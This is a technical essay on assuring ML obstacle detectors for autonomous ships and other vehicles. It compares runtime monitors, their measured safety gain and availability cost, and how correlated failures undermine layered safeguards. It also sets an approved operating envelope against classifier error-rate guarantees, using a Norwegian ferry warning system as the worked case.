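A detector can handle an unfamiliar image correctly. One trained only on white hulls may still find a red one, because the shape and the wake are the same. A detector can also make errors on familiar images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a trained model often gets even some of its training examples wrong.

Suppose the detector gets 5 per cent of 900 familiar images wrong and 20 per cent of 100 unfamiliar ones. That is 45 errors on familiar images and 20 on unfamiliar ones. A monitor that recognised unfamiliar images perfectly would reject those 100 and accept the rest, so it would catch only 20 of the 65 errors and discard 80 correct answers.

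Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. In their experiments, very good scores for spotting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by those scores did not identify the best one for catching errors. A monitor that flags unfamiliar images is still useful because it rejects images unlike those the detector was tested on. An assurance case can cite the monitor as a reason the test results apply to the images it accepts, but not as evidence that the detector's answers on those images are right.

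### The runway study

Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each kind on a landing task in which a small neural network draws a box around the runway in a camera image. The images came from LARD, a public dataset made with Google Earth. The ODD required clear daylight, a fully visible and properly marked runway, and an aircraft inside a standard approach cone. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and within 4 degrees of the runway's line.

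The researchers kept the 64 per cent of the 12,212 training images that met the position and angle limits. They trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five others for validation. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

The condition monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the approach cone. It did not check the weather, because the dataset has no weather records. The unfamiliarity monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are), and rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images. The error monitor recorded the network's internal values for correct detections in training, enclosed groups of similar values in numerical boxes, and raised an alarm when a new detection's values fell outside the boxes.

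An answer counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70 per cent of the area the two covered together. This is a strict test, so some of the errors are inaccurately placed boxes around runways that the network did find.

The study used three measures, each a share of all images. Safety gain is the share with a wrong answer that the monitor rejects, and residual hazard is the share with a wrong answer that it accepts. Availability cost is the share with a correct answer that it rejects. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

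| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Condition | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliarity | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Condition and unfamiliarity | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Condition and error | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
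| Unfamiliarity and error | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the three kinds complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 41 per cent of all images. Their safety gain was 9.7 per cent, compared with the 8.2 per cent expected from rejecting the same number of images at random. About 18 per cent of the accepted answers, the ones a pilot would use, were still wrong.

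To see why, let $e$ be the network's error rate, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the monitor rejects, and $b$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The error rate among accepted answers is

$$\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c)+(1-e)(1-b)}$$

This is lower than $e$ only if $c$ is greater than $b$. The condition monitor rejected 23 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of correct ones, so it barely separated them. The error monitor did better, rejecting 20 per cent of wrong answers and 8 per cent of correct ones. Adding the unfamiliarity monitor to these two reduced availability without making the accepted answers any more reliable. The condition monitor's poor score is easier to justify, because its purpose is to keep the aircraft within approved conditions, and an answer from outside them is unapproved even when it is right.

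### Fog, frosted glass and noise

In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The figures below are their results, re-expressed as separate shares of the wrong answers and of the correct answers.

| Images | Network's error rate | Unfamiliarity monitor rejects (wrong / correct) | Error monitor rejects (wrong / correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
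| Original | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Moderate frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

In heavy fog, the unfamiliarity monitor rejected almost every image, although the network was still right about 71 per cent of the time. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such images are rare in practice. They may be rare for an aircraft approved only for clear daylight, but a ship can spend whole nights in fog.

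The frosted blur is more worrying, because a film of salt on a ship's lens might have a similar effect. The network's error rate nearly doubled, but the unfamiliarity monitor still rejected about 19 per cent of the images. Evidently this kind of blur hardly changes the four properties that the monitor measures. With both monitors running, the error rate among accepted images was about 41 per cent, slightly higher than with no monitor.

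Under heavy noise, the error monitor rejected correct answers far more often than wrong ones. This is probably because it examines only the boxes the network draws, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway. This would be a serious defect for the small-boat detector, since a missed boat also leaves no box. The researchers judge that the monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

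### Safety gained and availability lost on the road

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used the same three measures for a camera-based vehicle detector. Their monitor learns readable rules that link driving conditions, such as weather, time of day and image contrast, to the detector's mistakes. From 6,127 road images, it formed ten groups of conditions and marked two as unreliable, one of them dark city streets on clear nights. The researchers excluded those two from the ODD and tested the monitor on new images from the remaining conditions.

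| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Readable rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the detector's error rate, which does not depend on the monitor. Here the sum ranges from 40 to 47 per cent, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the decision tree did no better than chance. The readable rules reduced availability only slightly, mainly because they seldom raised an alarm.

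The researchers also counted only the misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. These occurred in about 0.5 per cent of images, or roughly 11, and the readable rules caught none of them. The neural network caught most, but with an availability cost of 77 per cent. Salvi and colleagues state in their abstract that their monitor increased safety more than its rivals while maintaining availability, but only the claim about availability matches their figures. They suggest that the ODD had already removed most of the danger, although the detector still missed objects in about 40 per cent of the remaining images. The rules look more useful for drawing up an ODD, because an engineer can read them and ask why dark city streets cause trouble.

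A monitor designed to catch missed objects did considerably better. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained the monitor on general photographs labelled by whether a detector had missed anybody. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with a description of the whole image from a separate, general-purpose vision model, and rejects the image if the two do not match. It can therefore react to a missed person even though the detector drew no box.

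Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in the test photographs. With the monitor's false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. With three methods based on unfamiliarity, it found only 65.1 to 65.5 per cent.

The 5 per cent applies only to photographs in which the detector found everybody, so the monitor may reject many more than one photograph in 20. The test photographs contained four people on average. If the detector missed each person independently, it would miss at least one in about 83 per cent of photographs with four people. Rejecting photographs of crowds can also raise the monitor's score, but a monitor that did this would be of little use to a driver in a busy street.

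The benefit shrank on unfamiliar kinds of image. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. Averaged over six unfamiliar kinds, including sketches, cartoons and tattoos, it rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. The monitor accepted many cartoons in which the detector had missed most of the people, although Zimmermann and colleagues had expected the two models' descriptions to diverge, and so trigger an alarm, when an image was unfamiliar to either model. Their conclusion gives a figure of 85 per cent for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image, which their results contradict.

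### Monitors for ships

Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, built an unfamiliarity monitor for a ship's camera, with the draft MASS Code's requirement in mind. A vision-language model, which describes images in words, summarises each view in one sentence about objects and hazards that matter for navigation. A second model turns the sentence into a list of numbers $v$. The monitor compares it with the numbers $v_i$ for 1,000 ordinary scenes and calculates the score

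$$s = 1 - \max_i \frac{v \cdot v_i}{|v|\,|v_i|}$$

The score is close to zero if at least one ordinary scene has a very similar description. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 95 per cent of the ordinary scenes, each compared with all the others, would not trigger it.

The monitor detected all ten artificial hazards in the test, including a burning dock, ice sheets and floating containers, and gave false alarms for about 4 per cent of 100 ordinary images. With only ten hazards, the true detection rate could be as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The system processes an image every one or two seconds, so this false-alarm rate would mean one or two false alarms a minute, though they would probably come in clusters. Christensen and colleagues also ran the full sequence, from the alert through a cautious automatic manoeuvre to a human taking over, on a five-metre ferry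 prototype in a harbour.

Describing the scene in words lets the monitor react to what an object means, which it cannot learn from brightness and contrast. But if the vision-language model also overlooks a small unlit boat, it will describe an empty sea. The monitor will have many similar descriptions on file, so it is unlikely to flag the scene.

Other marine monitors observe the ship instead of its surroundings. Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025), in *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, trained one model to predict a vessel's motion up to a minute ahead and another to judge whether the predicted motion looks normal. They tested the pair on five simulated vessels with noisy sensors, rudder faults and sudden currents. A randomly chosen abnormal state scored as more unusual than a normal one up to 99 per cent of the time. A minute's warning could be valuable,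 but all the data came from simulation, where normal conditions are probably more regular than at sea.

Nico Jungbauer, of the German naval electronics company TKMS ATLAS ELEKTRONIK, proposes a graded response to uncertainty. When the detector's uncertainty about an object increases, the route planner would first leave more room around the object and then, if necessary, put the ship into a predefined safe condition. The idea deserves a trial because leaving more room reduces availability much less than shutting the detector down, but it works only for objects that the detector has found.

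### Who monitors the monitor?

Engineers add a monitor because they cannot list every scene in which the detector fails. They cannot list every failure of a trained monitor either, so it seems to need its own monitor, and so on without end.

The usual reply is that the monitor can make mistakes as long as it makes them in different cases from the detector. Let $D$ be the event that the detector misses a boat and $M$ the event that the monitor fails to raise an alarm about it. The chance that a boat goes unreported without any alarm is

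$$P(D \text{ and } M) = P(D)\,P(M \mid D)$$

If the detector misses 1 per cent of boats and the monitor overlooks 10 per cent of those misses, the crew gets no warning of one boat in 1,000. A second monitor, equally good and independent of the first, would reduce this to one in 10,000. No further monitors are needed once the figure is low enough. IMO uses similar reasoning in paragraph 7.9 of the MASS Code, where it expects safeguards to consist mainly of independent layers, with more layers where the risk is higher.

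The runway study gives this reply some support. Together, the three monitors caught 48 per cent of the errors in the original images, close to the roughly 51 per cent expected if each had caught errors independently of the others. The monitors used different evidence (flight data, image statistics and the network's internal values), which seems to have kept their failures nearly independent.

The reply also depends on the monitor and the detector failing independently, but bad weather can affect both. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists what disturbs seven common ship sensors, and includes rain or heavy rain for six of them: ordinary and thermal cameras, two types of ship's radar, short-range millimetre-wave radar, and lidar, which measures distance with a laser. The seventh, a receiver for transponder signals, cannot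 detect a small boat that carries no transponder.

Suppose 5 per cent of encounters happen in heavy rain.

| | Other weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 95% | 5% |
| Boats the detector misses | 1% | 40% |
| Missed boats the monitor overlooks | 10% | 90% |

Over all weather, the detector misses 2.95 per cent of boats. If testers measure the monitor separately, by hiding boats from the detector at random in the ship's usual mix of weather, they will find that it overlooks 14 per cent. Multiplying the two figures suggests that 0.4 per cent of boats go unreported without an alarm. The true figure is

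$$0.95 \times 0.01 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.40 \times 0.90 \approx 1.9\%$$

which is more than four times as high. About two-thirds of the detector's real misses happen in heavy rain, where the monitor is nearly useless, so it overlooks 64 per cent of them.

Adding a second monitor with the same weakness would cut the share of unreported boats only from 1.9 to 1.6 per cent, even if the two monitors failed independently of each other within each kind of weather. The estimate based on the separate measurements would fall sevenfold, to about 0.06 per cent, which is far too low.

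Something similar happened in the runway study. Heavy noise raised the network's error rate from 20 to 82 per cent and cut the share of errors that the error monitor caught from 20 to 6 per cent. The unfamiliarity monitor rejected all of those images, so a monitor that works differently can catch errors that the error monitor misses. The unfamiliarity monitor did not make up for the error monitor's misses on the moderately frosted images.

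An Administration should therefore ask how many of the detector's actual misses the monitor caught in each condition that could affect both. The tests need not cover every condition equally. In the rain example, 100 missed boats in heavy rain would reveal more about the danger than 1,000 in clear weather.

Engineers can also end the regress with a check that does not depend on a trained model. Many larger vessels broadcast their positions, so the ship can count how many of those in clear view the camera detector has found. Suppose the detector normally finds 95 per cent of these vessels, and an alarm sounds when it finds seven or fewer out of ten. The alarm will then sound in about 1 per cent of checks when the detector is working normally, and in about 83 per cent if a dirty lens has cut the detection rate to 60 per cent. These figures assume that the detector misses each vessel independently.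 Passing the check is only weak evidence that the detector is working well, because large ships are easier to find than small boats. However, a detector that misses large ships is almost certainly missing small boats too.

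## The two approaches applied to one ferry warning system

The ferry *Bastø VI* crosses the Oslofjord between Moss and Horten, among commercial ships, other ferries and leisure boats. Researchers in the Norwegian project SAFEMATE (Safe Maritime Autonomous Technology) used the ferry to test a system that warns officers of obstacles missing from the chart. Engineers could assure such a system through its operating envelope or design it as a classifier. With either approach, they have to work out when officers can rely on the absence of a warning.

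### What SAFEMATE built, tested and published

The project ran from 2021 to 2026 with a grant of 9.3 million kroner, according to the Research Council of Norway's *SAFE Maritime Autonomous TEchnology*. The partners were DNV, the ferry company Torghatten, the equipment makers Kongsberg Maritime and Kongsberg Discovery, and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They built the warning system and a set of assurance tools, and tested the system in bridge simulators and on the ferry. DNV's *Autonomy for maritime safety* adds that the work contributed to the company's AROS class notation.

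The prototype combined cameras, radar and transponder signals. In DNV's *SAFEMATE showing the way for autonomous shipping*, a Kongsberg director explains that the company used machine learning only to detect and classify objects. Deterministic software then calculated any route advice from the resulting map. This division helps assurance because engineers can check the route software against written rules, but it leaves most of the uncertainty in the detector. Errors can also arise when the system combines sensor data. For example, it might record one vessel as two, and the route software would then plan a route around a ship that does not exist.

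The ferry's equipment recorded hundreds of gigabytes of data a day, which Kongsberg compared with what the navigator did. This comparison can reveal false alarms and poor advice, but not an object that both the system and the navigator missed, such as a floating log.

The project's partners planned to document how the technology affected navigational performance and safety. The tests took place, according to the Research Council's record and DNV's accounts, but neither source gives a missed-detection or false-alarm rate. The record also lists no publications, although several papers credit the grant. Most of these are about simulation, but one set of experiments tested people. Seven deck officers each supervised a simulated container ship through eight encounters adapted from real traffic, with one or two minutes to accept or override a proposed manoeuvre. One officer intervened in seven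 of the eight encounters and another in only two. In one encounter, five of the seven officers intervened although experts had judged it unnecessary, and two of them brought the ship too close to another vessel without realising. Officers who said they understood the system's reasoning were not right more often than the others. The researchers had scripted the manoeuvres in advance, so the experiments tested the officers' supervision and not the ferry's software.

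### The engineering case

The claims, limits and rates for the ferry from here on are illustrative and do not come from SAFEMATE. An engineer would begin with a top claim, for example that on the approved crossing and within the approved limits, officers who use the system overlook no more dangerous obstacles than the same officers without it, and that its alarms create no serious new danger. The second part of the claim is needed because a new decision support tool can bring new risks to the bridge, as DNV's *Routeing and collision avoidance support system for ferries* recognises.

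The MASS Code excludes passenger ships, so the ferry's approval would depend on class rules and existing conventions. The Code's terms are still convenient for describing the envelope.

| Situation | State | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility over 2 miles, waves under 1 metre, all sensors working | Normal | Officers use the warnings alongside an ordinary lookout |
| One camera fails | Degraded | The display marks the blind sector, and a second person watches it |
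| Visibility of half a mile to 2 miles, or waves of 1 to 2 metres | Degraded | The display shows that detection is off, the ferry slows down, and a second lookout comes to the bridge |
| Visibility under half a mile, or waves over 2 metres | Fallback | The ferry stays in its berth or, if under way, holds position in an agreed waiting area |

As on the cargo ship, the detection range determines the speed limit. If the ferry travels at 12 knots and a boat approaches head-on at 6 knots, detection at one mile gives the officer 200 seconds. An officer who takes 112 seconds to respond, the slow case calculated earlier, has 88 seconds left for the turn.

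The evidence would include a hazard analysis, simulations, trials on the crossing and experiments with officers. A hazard analysis can also show which tests to run. *Integration Test Procedures for a Collision Avoidance Decision Support System Using STPA* (2023) uses one to derive tests of how hardware, software and people interact. For the ferry, such a test might check whether a warning still reaches the officer when the radar display is showing another alarm.

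### Testing with simulated encounters

Engineers can simulate thousands of encounters in the time it takes to stage one at sea. *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*, by Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, presents 55 standard situations in which a ship meets up to three others. The situations cover the main collision rules for head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters. Software that fails in any of these situations needs correcting before further tests. A set of 22 situations that Imazu proposed in 1987 fixes each ship's speed, course and position. Pedersen and colleagues regard this as a drawback, because a small change in any of the three can completely change how the software behaves.

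Their free software tool therefore generates variations. The user chooses when the ships should meet, and the tool works backwards to the other vessel's starting position. Suppose the ferry covers a distance $a$ before the meeting, the boat covers $b$, and the boat first appears at an angle $\beta$ from the ferry's bow. The boat's starting distance $s$ then satisfies

$$s^2 - 2as\cos\beta + a^2 = b^2$$

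At 12 knots, the ferry covers 3 miles in 15 minutes, and a 6-knot boat covers 1.5. If $\beta$ is 20 degrees to starboard, the boat could start 3.9 or 1.7 miles from the ferry. If it starts 3.9 miles away, it crosses from the right and the ferry must give way, but if it starts 1.7 miles away, the ferry is overtaking it. The tool keeps a starting position only if it produces the type of encounter the user asked for and the boat's path does not cross land.

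Simulation can also show how accurate the detector has to be. In *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) added random errors to the other ship's detected position and ran each encounter 1,000 times at each error level. In a crossing, the average closest distance fell from 358 metres without errors to about 330 metres when the errors had a standard deviation of 8 metres. In a head-on encounter, it fell only from 374 to about 365 metres, even with errors above 15 metres. An engineer could use such results to set a limit on position error, but should base it on the closest passes among the 1,000 runs, because an average can hide a few near-collisions.

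Løvoll and colleagues assumed these errors rather than measuring them on real sensors, and their simulated sea was calm and open. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026) models water depth and the effect of weather on sensors, which would make the tests more relevant to a fjord. A more serious limitation for the ferry is that the reported results do not show the effect of varying how often the system misses a vessel. An 8-metre position error reduced the ship's clearance by about 28 metres, but failing to detect a boat on a collision course could eliminate it.

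Other researchers search for failures directly. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a search for combinations of ship tracks that end in a collision. The software under test handles threats one at a time. The researchers already knew about this weakness, so the case is a better test of whether the search finds known faults than unexpected ones.

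The collision rate in a search must be corrected to estimate the failure rate in real traffic, because the search over-represents difficult encounters. If 50 of 10,000 encounters end in collision, the uncorrected rate is 0.5 per cent. If those 50 are, on average, a hundredth as common in real traffic as in the search, the estimated failure rate is $50 \times 0.01/10{,}000$, or 0.005 per cent. This correction works only if the search picks encounters at random with known probabilities and can generate every kind of encounter that leads to a collision.

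With so many runs, a computer also has to judge the results. In Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, the researchers write eight collision rules as formulas about how a situation develops over time. A requirement that the ferry always stay at least 200 metres from another vessel, for example, gives the score

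$$\rho = \min_t\,\bigl[d(t) - 200\bigr]$$

where $d(t)$ is the distance in metres at time $t$. A positive score is a pass, and its size is the margin. The researchers demonstrated their formulas in one simulated situation. The collision rules also contain phrases such as "ample time", so somebody has to choose a number before the computer can check anything.

All these methods test the collision-avoidance software better than they test the detector. *Assessing autonomous ship navigation using bridge simulators enhanced by cycle-consistent adversarial networks* points out that a simulator can look realistic to a navigator without being realistic enough to test object detection. It proposes using a trained network to alter the simulated images before the detector receives them. This may help, but engineers would have to check that the network does not erase small boats or make them easier to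 see.

The methods also barely account for how officers behave. Pedersen and colleagues suggest testing decision support in the same encounters used to test an autonomous ship, assuming that the operator strictly follows the advice, but the seven officers in the simulator experiments clearly did not. The ferry's engineering case therefore still lacks measurements of how often the detector misses an obstacle and how often the officer then fails to see it.

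### The classifier design

A classifier designer would begin with the obstacles the detector misses. The classifier's input is a minute of sensor data. The designer could define "unsafe" to mean that an uncharted object large enough to damage the ferry, or any object carrying a person, will come within 100 metres of the ferry's track in the next four minutes, and label every other case "safe". Suppose that one minute in 1,000 is unsafe and a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm.

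The designer also needs an abstention rule for uncertain cases. With the costs used earlier for a quiet prompt, including officers who overlook 4 per cent of obstacles after one, the lowest expected harm comes from these responses:

- below a probability of 0.02 per cent, the system stays silent;
- from 0.02 to 2 per cent, it prompts the officer to check a bearing;
- above 2 per cent, it sounds the full alarm.

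Suppose the detector is as good as the one in the earlier bell-curve example, which could miss 1 per cent of unsafe cases while giving false alarms in 1 per cent of safe ones. If the ferry is under way for ten hours a day, its officers would get about one false full alarm and 13 unnecessary prompts a day. The system would stay silent in about 0.4 per cent of unsafe minutes.

The 0.4 per cent figure comes from a model of the scores, so the designer has to test it. The test described earlier, 299 dangerous obstacles without a miss, would support a limit of 1 per cent, but even a detector with a true miss rate of 0.4 per cent would pass it only about 31 per cent of the time.

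A ferry on a fixed route is close to ideal for such a test because its crossings are much the same from day to day. Collecting the examples in normal service, at ten hours a day, would take about 500 days, which would cover every season. However, 300 sightings of the same moored pontoon would count as only one obstacle.

### What each approach supplies to the other

The 1 per cent limit is arbitrary unless it is linked to the ferry's safety. Suppose trials show that officers without the system overlook 10 per cent of dangerous obstacles. In the worst case, officers with the system overlook every obstacle for which it gives no signal. They also overlook 4 per cent of those that trigger only a prompt, which for this detector adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the total share overlooked. The top claim therefore holds as long as the system gives no signal for less than about 9.8 per cent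 of dangerous obstacles.

An owner who wants some margin could set the limit on the miss rate at 5 per cent. The detector would then have to detect only 59 test obstacles without a miss, and one with a true miss rate of 0.4 per cent would pass about 80 per cent of the time. With the safety argument, the test is a fifth of its original size, and the conclusion no longer depends on the officer and the detector missing different obstacles. But the 10 per cent figure now needs evidence as well. A missed log and a missed kayaker also count equally towards the rate, so an Administration should ask for a separate limit for obstacles that carry people.

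The test result in turn applies only to the conditions covered by the test. Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022) argue in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* that a trained model's performance can be quantified within the domain of its training data, and that a restricted envelope may make approval easier. If all 59 obstacles appeared in visibility over 2 miles, the result does not support relying on the system in fog. Officers could not tell from the statistics alone when to stop relying on the system, so the envelope specifies that they should stop in fog.

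Engineers can write this dependence down as an assurance contract. Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification*, applies contracts to collision avoidance on an autonomous ferry and uses simulation to check whether the system meets them. For the warning system, the contract could be

$$x \in O_{\text{clear}} \ \Rightarrow\ P(\text{silent} \mid \text{unsafe}) \le 0.05$$

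where $x$ stands for the current conditions and $O_{\text{clear}}$ for the part of the envelope in which officers may rely on the detector. The envelope and its monitors have to establish the left side, and the classifier test supports the right side, with 95 per cent confidence. A gap in either leaves the top claim without support.

### The approaches side by side

Formal classifier design can produce a tested error rate or a proof. The table lists them separately because they fail in different ways.

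| | Approved envelope with assurance case | Classifier with tested error rate | Classifier with proved property |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it guarantees | No mathematical guarantee: an approving body accepts that the ferry is safe enough | The system stays silent on at most 5% of dangerous obstacles | No input in a stated region produces a forbidden output |
| Over what domain | A named crossing, with limits on weather, speed and crew | Encounters like those in the test | A set of numerical inputs or a list of scenarios |
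| How strongly | As strongly as the evidence and the reviewers' judgement allow | With 95% confidence | With certainty, if the assumptions hold |
| Main assumptions | The hazard list is complete, the crew follow procedures, and the ferry can detect its limits | The examples are independent, representative and correctly labelled | The property captures what matters, and the installed software matches the verified model |
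| What follows a violation | A planned response, such as slowing down and calling a lookout | The stated rate no longer applies, and no response follows unless a monitor detects the change | The proof no longer applies, and no response follows unless a monitor detects the change |
| How updates are handled | Engineers review the affected claims and repeat tests | The designer sets a new threshold and tests it on fresh examples | The designer runs the verifier again |
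| Who answers for it | The owner and master for operation, and the approving body for its decision | The designer for the test, but nobody for the ferry as a whole | The designer for the proof, but nobody for the ferry as a whole |

Updates cause problems in every column. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) note in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* that current European rules on marine equipment require consideration of design changes but do not explicitly require new software tests. Engineers can easily rerun the 55 standard encounters before each update. This would reveal a new fault in the route software, but it would not test a retrained detector if the simulator supplies the other vessels' positions directly.

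The supplier could instead rerun the test on the same 59 recorded obstacles, but each reuse weakens the test. A detector that misses 5 per cent of obstacles has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the supplier tries ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 39 per cent. An independent tester should therefore keep some examples that the supplier never sees, and replace them from time to time.

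Responsibility is clearest under the engineering approach, but it is changing there too. Vasanthan and colleagues argue that testers inherit some of the navigators' operational responsibility as software takes over navigators' tasks. For an advisory system, this would be unfair to the tester if the officer can still ignore the advice. Holding the officer responsible would also be unfair if the tester accepted a detector with an unknown miss rate. The approval should therefore record which errors the officer is expected to catch and the evidence that officers can catch them.

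### Whether an approved envelope is a proof

An envelope and a proof are easy to confuse because both apply only under stated conditions. In section 4.3 of the theoretical paper on safety gates, Scrivens describes the verifier's guarantee as safety within a defined operating domain and calls this "standard in formal methods", citing DO-178C and ISO 26262.

The general point is correct, because every proof has assumptions and formal methods normally state them. However, DO-178C and ISO 26262 are poor examples, because a developer can comply with either without proving that the product is safe throughout its operating domain. DO-178C, which aviation authorities accept as a basis for approving aircraft software, sets objectives for planning, requirements, reviews, testing and traceability. A supplement, DO-333, explains how developers can use formal proofs to meet some of these objectives, but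 the proofs are optional. ISO 26262, on the functional safety of road vehicles, lists formal verification as one of several possible methods and does not require it. It also covers hazards from malfunctions, whereas a detector that works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian falls mainly under a separate standard, ISO 21448.

Scrivens's domain also differs from an envelope because it is a finite list of scenarios, each with a start and a target, while an envelope covers every combination of conditions within its limits. If the 55 standard encounters formed the list, a proof would cover only those 55, and not an encounter in which the boat started 50 metres farther east. Scrivens is right that a classifier's statistical guarantee is also restricted to a domain, but sampling encounters at random at least supports a statement about untested encounters.

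Engineers could try to fill the gaps between scenarios with the same reasoning that Scrivens applies to changes in a controller. Suppose the ferry passes the boat with at least 150 metres to spare in every test, and moving the boat's starting point by 1 metre changes the closest distance by at most half a metre. Each test would then rule out a collision from any starting point within 300 metres of the one tested. About 170 tests would cover a square of fjord three miles wide, for a single course and speed of the boat.

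Collision-avoidance software chooses between different turns, so moving a boat by 1 metre might switch the proposed turn from starboard to port, and the closest distance could then change by hundreds of metres. The half-metre limit fails wherever such a switch occurs, and adding more tests does not restore it. Engineers would have to find every switch and analyse each side separately. This may be possible for deterministic route software, but for a camera detector they do not have a complete list of the conditions that affect it.

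An approved envelope is therefore a restriction on use. Some parts of it may rest on proofs, such as a proof that an alarm sounds whenever measured visibility falls below 2 miles, but the decision to approve the whole envelope rests on tests and judgement. Vasanthan and colleagues describe testing as continuing until people may assume that the remaining risk is acceptable, with a human tester typically making the final decision.

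The ferry may sail inside its envelope under either approach, but the distinction matters if it hits a boat there. If there was a proof that this could not happen, investigators would know that the proof or one of its assumptions was wrong. Under an ordinary approval, the collision could be part of the risk that the Administration accepted, and one accident may not justify narrowing the limits. A restriction also has an advantage over a proof, because keeping the ferry in its berth in thick fog prevents collisions at sea even if nobody can prove anything about how the detector performs in fog.

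### Complaints from both sides

An engineer could object that formal classifier design gives exact results for a task that nobody can define exactly. *Assuring Safe Implementation of Decision Support Functionality based on Data-driven Methods* (2020) points out that object detection depends on perceiving the environment, which rules can specify only in part. The definition of "unsafe" used for the ferry excludes a swimmer 110 metres from its track, so a detector could meet its 5 per cent limit without reporting a swimmer whom a careful officer would want to know about.

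The classifier designer can answer that engineers face the same problem. Somebody must also decide which objects count in a sea trial and how late a warning may come, and leaving those decisions unwritten does not improve them. The designer can also specify the task through examples, by asking several experienced officers to label recordings, and report how often they disagree. This works well for obstacles that somebody has recorded, but the ferry still needs an ordinary lookout for objects that nobody thought to include.

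The designer objects that engineering practice lets reviewers approve a system without knowing how often it fails. They may judge it "safe enough" on the basis of 55 simulated encounters, a successful season and the confidence of experienced people, and no single result would prove them wrong. The public accounts of SAFEMATE, for example, describe a sensible programme of tests, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether the detector misses one obstacle in ten or one in 1,000.

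Engineers can reply that a miss rate covers only one part of the ferry's safety. It does not show whether the officer hears the alarm, whether the ferry can turn in time or who takes over when a camera fails, and some of those questions need judgement because nobody has enough data. That lack of data justifies using judgement for rare events and unfamiliar hazards, but not leaving out a rate that testers could measure with 59 well-chosen obstacles. An Administration should refuse to let the system replace a lookout until it has that figure.
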